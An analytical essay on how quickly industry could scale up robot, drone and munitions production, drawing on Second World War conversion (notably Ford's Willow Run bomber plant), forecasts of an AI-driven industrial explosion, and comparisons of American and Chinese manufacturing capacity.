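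Many of the largest war plants were new. Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* lists the Dodge and Buick plants in Chicago as new construction. Annual production of machine tools rose 50-fold during the war, and by the end of it the government owned about 90% of aircraft manufacturing capacity.

Brian Potter's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024) explains why companies outside the aircraft industry found planes so hard to build. Before the war, planes were assembled largely by hand and cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as cars. Car makers supplied engines and parts in huge quantities, but Ford was the only outside company to deliver many complete planes. It built them at Willow Run, a new factory in Michigan on land Henry Ford owned.

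Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, sketched the plant on hotel notepaper and planned for one B-24 bomber an hour. In his memoir, quoted in Strategos' *Willow Run*, he wrote that the plant "came through on schedule". The plant did reach one an hour, but only after a very slow start.

| Date | Months after groundbreaking | Event at Willow Run |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1941 | 0 | Ford breaks ground |
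| 15 May 1942 | 13 | First bomber flies |
| September 1943 | 29 | Army air command suggests a government takeover |
| End of 1943 | 32 | Total output reaches 1,315 complete aircraft |
| March 1944 | 35 | Plant makes one aircraft every 63 minutes |
| August 1944 | 40 | Output peaks at 428 aircraft in a month |
| May 1945 | 49 | Production ends |

Willow Run averaged about 66 complete aircraft a month from the first flight to the end of 1943, and about 320 a month after that. It made 6,791 in all, plus 1,893 kits for other factories to assemble. Sorensen's "bomber an hour" meant 18 a day, so the plant was evidently not running round the clock, which is why 428 a month is lower than the phrase suggests. By the time the plant was working well, the army wanted the larger B-29. The dates come from the Ann Arbor District Library, Business Insider, The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor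 Company Willow Run Plant* and History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*.

Engineering work caused much of the delay. Ford found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the B-24 and that many contradicted each other, so it replaced 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000. Nine hundred people worked in shifts, seven days a week, to design the tooling, which included over 30,000 stamping dies. This supports Shulman's view that a conversion under AI direction could go faster, because an AI could plausibly do most of that design work in days, though someone would still have to cut the dies. The plant also needed nearly 50,000 workers at its peak, and the government had to build a road and housing for them.

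Other manufacturers had similar trouble. Nearly every American aircraft model took more than a year to get from the fifth plane to the 500th, and designs kept changing throughout. Humanoid robots are at a similarly early stage. The wartime record suggests that a car company's engineers, managers and suppliers would be very useful for making them, but that the company would have to remove much of the equipment on its assembly lines.

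Tesla is now trying to convert car assembly space to robot production at its factory in Fremont, California. In 2026 it removed the Model S and Model X assembly lines in 46 days, and it plans to make a million Optimus humanoids a year in the space, according to Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* (2026). Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American car plant takes much longer, six to ten months. Tesla doesn't expect to ship Optimus until 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

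### Robot output in 2026, and at wartime rates

The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, and output was doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary a lot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese companies. In Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments at more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total. Some counts leave out robots on wheels, which may explain some of the gap.

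According to HumanoidMegaHub, Counterpoint, the firm behind the 22,000 figure, counted another 16,000 in the third quarter. That is an annual rate of 64,000, so growth is roughly keeping up with the six-month trend. Reaching a billion a year would take another 14 doublings.

Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for the full-sized Optimus. AgiBot, the largest maker, took in about $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot, well below the $100,000 that Todd started from. But theme parks, shops and other public venues drove most of the third-quarter growth, so it is weak evidence of how many robots factories would buy.

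Denain and Rivière use the Second World War to estimate how much a sudden surge in demand could speed up robot production. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before its wartime surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, while annual growth in tank production rose from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold. In their most comparable cases, the annual growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, a similar increase would imply production of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

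Their estimates are lower when based directly on factories and parts. They think 1.5 to 3 million robots a year is clearly achievable by then and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would need unusual luck, especially with reducers. These estimates assume that ordinary human managers are in charge and don't account for robots that build robots.

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes the wartime conversion and depicts "something similar, except faster", with superintelligent AI in charge. AIs direct workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, existing factories switch to making robots, and by the end of 2028 they make a million a month. If these were all humanoids, output would have to grow almost 190-fold from its late-2026 rate in a little over two years, doubling about every four months.

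In a comment on Todd's article, *How quickly could robots scale up*, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, guessed that without such AI, a war economy that depended on humanoids might increase production about tenfold a year at first. He based this on combat aircraft production, which he took to have risen tenfold over one to two years. His guess looks too high, because total aircraft output rose less than tenfold in the two years from 1940 to 1942.

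### Why growth might outpace the war

Wartime factories eventually ran short of workers, but a robot industry could build robots to do the work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes the resulting feedback loop, in which robot factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate.

The first stage still relies on people. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could double output by making individual workers more productive, triple it by running firms as well as the best ones, and double it again by moving office workers into manual jobs. Together these gains multiply to 12, which they round to about ten. The threefold gain is the most doubtful, because top firms may owe their lead partly to better machines or products. American factories raised output per hour by only about a fifth from 1939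 to 1944, though they hired millions of inexperienced people in that period. Gains on a single product could be much larger. Boeing cut the labour needed to assemble a B-17 from over 140,000 hours in 1941 to under 20,000 in 1944.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The note makes two estimates of how fast production could then grow. American manufacturing produces about half as much value each year as its buildings and machines are worth, so the first estimate is that it could reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one or less. The second estimate resembles Shulman's payback calculation. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months, but the cost of new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and savings on human thinking shorten it again to about one. Davidson and Hadshar conclude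 in one place that the first doublings would take about a year, and in another that they would take "a few years". A few years seems the safer estimate, given that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

Damon Binder presents the most detailed model in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and no other new technology. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

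The method asks how fast such an economy could copy itself if it consumed nothing. In simplified form, let x be the output of every industry, A the materials and services used up per unit of output, K the equipment and buildings needed per unit, and δ the share of K that wears out each year. The maximum growth rate g is the one that satisfies

x = Ax + δKx + gKx

In Binder's calculation, output has to cover the inputs it uses up, the replacement of worn-out capital and the new capital needed for growth. He counts robots and computer chips as additional equipment that replaces human workers. He finds that output could double about every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction delays. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference, because they are a small part of what such an economy has to build.

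An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, according to Binder. Half is a larger share than the United States devoted to the Second World War, even at the peak of war spending. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output, and it would lack the workers to staff many more factories even if it invested more.

The yearly doubling also describes an economy that already has the right mix of machines, which ours doesn't. Using a simpler, 71-sector model of the transition, Binder finds that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would reach tens of millions a year within a few years, which is close to what the car industry's floor space allows and far below Shulman's billion.

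### Dexterity, parts and permission

All these forecasts depend on robots that can do the work, and so far robots mostly can't. Denain and Rivière say that most humanoids can't do much useful work yet and that people buy them mainly for research and marketing. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* doubts that robots are "anywhere close to what's needed", and the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks expects a lot of hype followed by disappointment.

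Binder replies that the hardware is good enough and that control has been the problem. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-fingered hook. This is good evidence that skilled control can make up for crude hands. But a short doubling time requires robots to match human speed at every step of building another robot, and these examples don't show that they could.

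Parts are a more immediate problem. One reader of Todd's article objected that a car plant depends on layers of suppliers and that precise machines with many joints are still largely handmade, and thought scaling up would take 20 years. That is probably too pessimistic, since reducers need neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. But robots with dexterous hands might each need three times as many reducers, which would offset much of that growth.

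Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. This assumes that they could all learn it and would be willing to move.

Regulation could slow the build-out at every stage. The Asterisk speaker notes that Waymo has working self-driving cars but will still take years to replace most taxis because it needs factories and permits. Binder accepts that regulation will delay robots but doubts it can stop them, because any state or country that allowed robots would grow much richer than its neighbours. That is a reasonable answer for a forecast over decades, but less useful for a scenario with specific dates. If output doubles every year, a delay of two or three years cuts output on a given date to between a quarter and an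 eighth of what the scenario predicts.

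## Whether the United States still has the industry to mobilize

A country can convert only the factories it has. In 1940 the United States had the world's largest industrial base (the factories, suppliers, skilled workers and materials available for production). The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the country has since lost most of that advantage.

In *People are realizing that the Arsenal of Democracy is gone*, a Noahpinion blog post from around the end of 2023, Smith uses Roosevelt's phrase to mean the amount of military equipment the country could make in a long war against a major power such as China. This definition excludes the size of the existing forces and the defence budget, only about a third of which goes on developing and buying weapons. Smith writes about weapons throughout, and his posts on this theme mention AI mainly as software that will let drones navigate by themselves,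 so his conclusions may not hold for data centres or robots.

### Ships, shells and suppliers

Smith writes that China can build 200 times as many ships as the United States. The figure appears to come from a US Office of Naval Intelligence slide, which put the annual capacity of Chinese shipyards at about 23 million tons and that of American yards at under 100,000. Most of that capacity is for cargo ships and tankers, so the ratio exaggerates China's lead in warships. But merchant yards can help with naval work in a war, which is why Smith wants to revive American commercial shipbuilding. Smith also quotes the strategist A. Wess Mitchell, who wrote that China's navy was adding about 130 vessels every four years while the US Navy planned 75 over ten. At those rates, China adds ships about four times as fast.

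He also wrote that even with its best efforts, America could produce only a ninth as many artillery shells as it could have in 1995. Output has grown since. The defence analysts Eyck Freymann and Harry Halem report in the Hoover Institution's *The Defense Industrial Base* that American factories made about 15,000 standard 155 mm shells a month before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and 28,000 by May 2024. The plan was to reach 70,000 by 2025 and 85,000 by 2028. Ukraine was firing 90,000 to 150,000 a month.

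Shell output nearly doubled in a little over two years, whereas American munitions output rose about fifteenfold from 1940 to 1942. Much of the difference is probably due to the country being at peace. According to Freymann and Halem, contractors hesitated to pay for capacity that might stand idle after a year or two, because the Pentagon had previously asked them to expand and then cancelled the orders.

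The network of suppliers has shrunk as well. The defence industry employed 3 million people in 1985 and 1.1 million recently, according to Defense Logistics Agency figures that Smith quotes. The same figures show that the agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, lost 22% of its vendors between 2016 and 2022. Freymann and Halem count more than fifty companies that made major aerospace and defence systems in 1991, and mergers have since concentrated that work in six.

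Smith thinks the deeper problem is deindustrialization. Manufacturing is about a tenth of the American economy and about a quarter of China's. In a later Noahpinion post, from late 2024, he cites a UN Industrial Development Organization projection that China will account for 45% of world industrial production in 2030, up from 6% in 2000. That would match or exceed the combined share of the United States and all its allies.

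The projection looks steep. China's share was roughly 30% in the early 2020s and had been growing by about one percentage point a year, and at that pace it would reach 45% only in the mid-2030s. But even 30% is nearly twice the current American share of around 16%. It is also about the same share of world manufacturing as the United States had shortly before it rearmed, which the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated at 31% for 1938, a slump year.

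Smith argues that China's government deliberately encourages overproduction. Cheap loans and subsidies lead Chinese firms to make more than they can sell at home, and the surplus drives foreign competitors out of business. Those competitors' countries then have fewer factories to convert if war comes. Free-market countries struggle to resist this in peacetime because cheap imports make their citizens better off.

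He proposes tariffs on militarily useful Chinese goods, subsidies for domestic manufacturing, and a common market outside China big enough for other countries' firms to match Chinese scale. He complains that Republicans offer the tariffs but also tax allies' goods, and that Democrats offer the subsidies but slow construction with permits and contracting rules. For the arms industry, he wants the government to sign multiyear contracts and buy similar products from more than one supplier.

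### Short wars and long wars

In Patel's 2024 interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Aschenbrenner extends the worry to AI. He says the two sides fight a short war mostly with the weapons they already have, while production matters more in a long one. He argues that Germany had to win quickly because it knew it could not outproduce a coalition that included the United States. He thinks America may now be in a similar position, able to win a short war over Taiwan but at a disadvantage in a long one.

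American missile stocks support him on this. Freymann and Halem write in *The Arsenal of Democracy* (Texas National Security Review, December 2025) that, judging by the best public war games, the United States would probably win a large war with China today. But they cite estimates of fewer than 3,000 JASSMs (long-range missiles that aircraft fire at targets on land) and around 400 of the anti-ship version, and think American forces could run out of missiles within weeks. Chris Brose, an executive at the weapons company Anduril, also argues in the Hoover Institution's *Anduril's Chris Brose Fighting Next War* that the United States built its forces for short conflicts. Anduril sells the cheaper autonomous weapons he recommends, but analysts who don't sell them reach similar conclusions about the problem.

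In AI, the chips that companies have already installed are the equivalent of the existing stock. If AGI needs only the clusters that companies can build in the next few years, America's present lead may be enough. If it needs a trillion-dollar cluster, or if the winner is whoever can run ten times as much superintelligence, Aschenbrenner fears that China could outbuild the United States. He also worries that once countries can use AGI to expand robot factories and drone production very quickly, China might allow that expansion while America holds it back.

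### Chips, electricity and robots

The United States is far ahead on compute. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. A large gap is also hard to close while the leader keeps growing. In a hypothetical case where China's largest AI data centre had 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, and the American site doubled in capacity every year, the Chinese site would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to catch up in five years.

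China has the advantage in electricity. It generates over 1,100 GW on average, more than twice as much as the United States, so the 100 GW cluster in Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030 would use less than a tenth of China's output. China is therefore mainly short of chips, while American companies have more trouble getting power. How long the American lead lasts may depend on which shortage is easier to fix. The United States already knows how to build power plants, whereas China still has to develop much of its advanced chip industry under export controls.

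China installs nearly 295,000 industrial robots a year, 54% of the world total, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The robotic dividend*, which cites the 2025 *World Robotics* report. The United States installs about 34,000. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (2026) describes a car plant in Chongqing where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles help make a car every minute, at 20% less than the usual cost. China also makes nearly all the world's humanoids, according to one Chinese industry count. But its lead in installing robots may not extend to designing them. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) still lists industrial robotics among the fields that American, Japanese or European firms lead.

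The parts inside small drones may matter more, because robots need many of the same ones. Smith reports in *How Chinese drones could defeat America* (Noahpinion, 2025) that China had 77% of the world's battery manufacturing capacity in 2022. American companies cancelled more battery projects in the first quarter of 2025 than in the previous two years combined. China also makes most electric motors, largely because it makes most of the magnets inside them and mines and refines almost all the rare earths the magnets need. When China restricted rare earth exports to the United States in 2025, it severely disrupted several American industries.

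### What a billion drones would take

Feldmann and Keselman (2025), in *Factories First*, are more optimistic than Smith about American factories. They think Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool within a year to make a billion armed drones annually, and they check part by part whether the United States could ever do the same. The table compares their figures for American industry with the number of parts required. The number of motors is based on four per drone, as on an ordinary quadcopter.

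| Part | Needed for a billion drones a year | American industry |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 1 billion pounds of plastic | 130 billion pounds of plastic a year |
| Batteries | 0.25 terawatt-hours | 0.8 terawatt-hours a year, projected for 2026 |
| Motors | 4 billion | Over a billion precision car parts a year |
| Cameras | 1 billion or more | Millions of car cameras a year |
| Circuit boards | 1 billion or more | About 4% of world output, once 30% |
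| Assembly | 10 billion parts to fit | 300 billion car parts fitted a year |

Plastic is clearly not an obstacle. Smith cites an estimate that China does 82% of the world's injection moulding, but a country with a small share of world output can still have far more than it needs for one purpose. Assembly also looks manageable, though these figures imply about 3% of the car industry's work, not the 1% Feldmann and Keselman give.

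The robots' batteries would take nearly a third of projected American battery capacity, which would seriously hurt electric car production. Motors and cameras look harder to supply than Feldmann and Keselman suggest. Each motor contains several machined parts, so suppliers would have to make perhaps ten times as many precision parts as they do now, and camera output would have to grow by much more than that.

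Their figures for China may also be too optimistic. Their estimate that a billion drones would use less than 5% of Chinese battery output implies that China makes over 5 terawatt-hours of batteries a year. The whole world had the capacity to make only about 3 terawatt-hours in 2024.

The proposal for the United States is to make drones at a rate of one million a year after 12 months, ten million in the third year and 100 million by the fifth. This hundredfold rise over four years would require output to double about every seven months, slightly faster than American munitions output grew from 1939 to 1943. The first target is plausible, since Ukraine was making thousands of small drones a day in 2025 and expected to pass 10,000 a day, or 3.7 million a year, although most of the parts came from China.

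The later steps would probably cost more than the $25–30 billion they want Congress to authorize over five years. If output grew smoothly along their path, the total would be about 145 million drones, and the money would cover at most about $205 for each. They expect American-made motors to cost $30 apiece, so a drone with four motors would have at most about $85 left for the battery, camera, warhead and other parts.

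### Allies and early planning

Freymann and Halem agree with Smith about how serious the problem is, but they think the United States and its allies can fix it at a reasonable cost. They recommend signing multiyear contracts for munitions, producing missiles jointly with Japan, and using the Defense Production Act to address bottlenecks such as rocket motors. They also recommend banning Chinese civilian drones across the alliance, which would give allied makers a protected market big enough to bring their costs down.

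Their Hoover Institution chapter is less hopeful about conversion, arguing that the country can no longer expand its arms industry quickly by repurposing civilian factories, because modern aircraft and warships depend on specialized materials, electronics and long supply chains. They doubt that the Defense Production Act would help much with finished weapons, since a government order can't supply missing parts or skilled workers. That sounds right for a fighter jet, but less so for a drone with about ten main parts. Elsewhere they warn that China could turn its civilian drone factories to military production in a crisis. AI chips are like fighter jets in this respect, and humanoid robots are somewhere between jets and drones.

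The military analyst Tyler Hacker thinks the best preparation is to plan early. *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet* (Hacker, 2025) describes how American officers in the 1920s and 1930s surveyed factories and made arrangements for wartime production. More than 90% of wartime ordnance contracts later went to companies they had surveyed. The gunmaker Winchester judged that the early contact had saved a year in expanding production of the M1 rifle. Even so, many items took two to three years to reach full production, though the planners had expected mobilization to take 18 months. A similar survey of the firms that make transformers, turbines and robot gearboxes would cost very little compared with the AI build-out.

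Whether allies close the gap with China depends on the measure. The United States and its allies produce more than half of world GDP, but the UN projection has China alone matching their manufacturing by 2030. Hacker thinks that together they rival China on many measures, but warns that GDP alone isn't enough to produce weapons. Allies would help a great deal in shipbuilding, because South Korea and Japan have large, efficient yards. Smith wants to order naval vessels from them and says this would require repealing the Jones Act, but that law covers cargo shipped between American ports. A separate statute requires naval vessels to be built in the United States.

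Allied production is less useful to the United States in a war than in peacetime. Japan and South Korea are within range of Chinese missiles, and American cargo ships would have to carry the goods produced there. The average ship in the US reserve fleet for military transport is over 45 years old. These problems don't arise in a peacetime AI race, and the United States already relies on Taiwanese chip factories and on chipmaking machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

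### Whether an authoritarian state would build faster

Authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion in which robots build more robots. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill, January 2026) discusses this possibility and asks whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still win the race for industrial dominance. The usual argument is that an authoritarian state can override workers, residents and regulators who stand in the way of new factories.

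Recent events in China count against this. Its regulators reportedly stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles after a mass robotaxi failure in Wuhan, according to The Korea Times' *China's biggest weakness on AI* (2026), and state media have criticized companies for considering AI-driven layoffs. A government with the power to impose a technology can also stop it nationwide, and may do so if it fears unrest. Hacker adds that the profit motive served America better in the Second World War than central control served its enemies, and that Chinese industry might mass-produce the wrong weapons or adapt too slowly. But he understates how far the war counts against complacency about markets, because the American government paid for most of the factories and decided what they made.

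A small lead could matter a lot if growth keeps speeding up. Davidson works through the logic in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), using the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. An economy that follows this path grows at a rate of kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast and pulls further ahead. Left to itself, the largest economy would eventually produce almost everything.

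Trade changes the result because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world GDP, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading among themselves. But Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American GDP to the rest of the world's grew by the same factor, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 70% of world GDP.

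Davidson's strongest counterargument is that technology spreads. Even if American companies led in AI, most of the world's workers and factories would be abroad, and the companies would compete to sell AI services there. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build the first advanced robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made American firms richer, which would push customers towards Chinese AI. He thinks it is more realistic for an alliance to share its AI among members and withhold it from authoritarian countries. Export controls on chips are already a step in that direction.

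A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would spread much less easily once AIs did the research, because human employees would no longer know anything worth leaking. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start in AI could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. Such an embargo is a serious possibility for the United States, which still depends on China for most of its magnets and rare earths.
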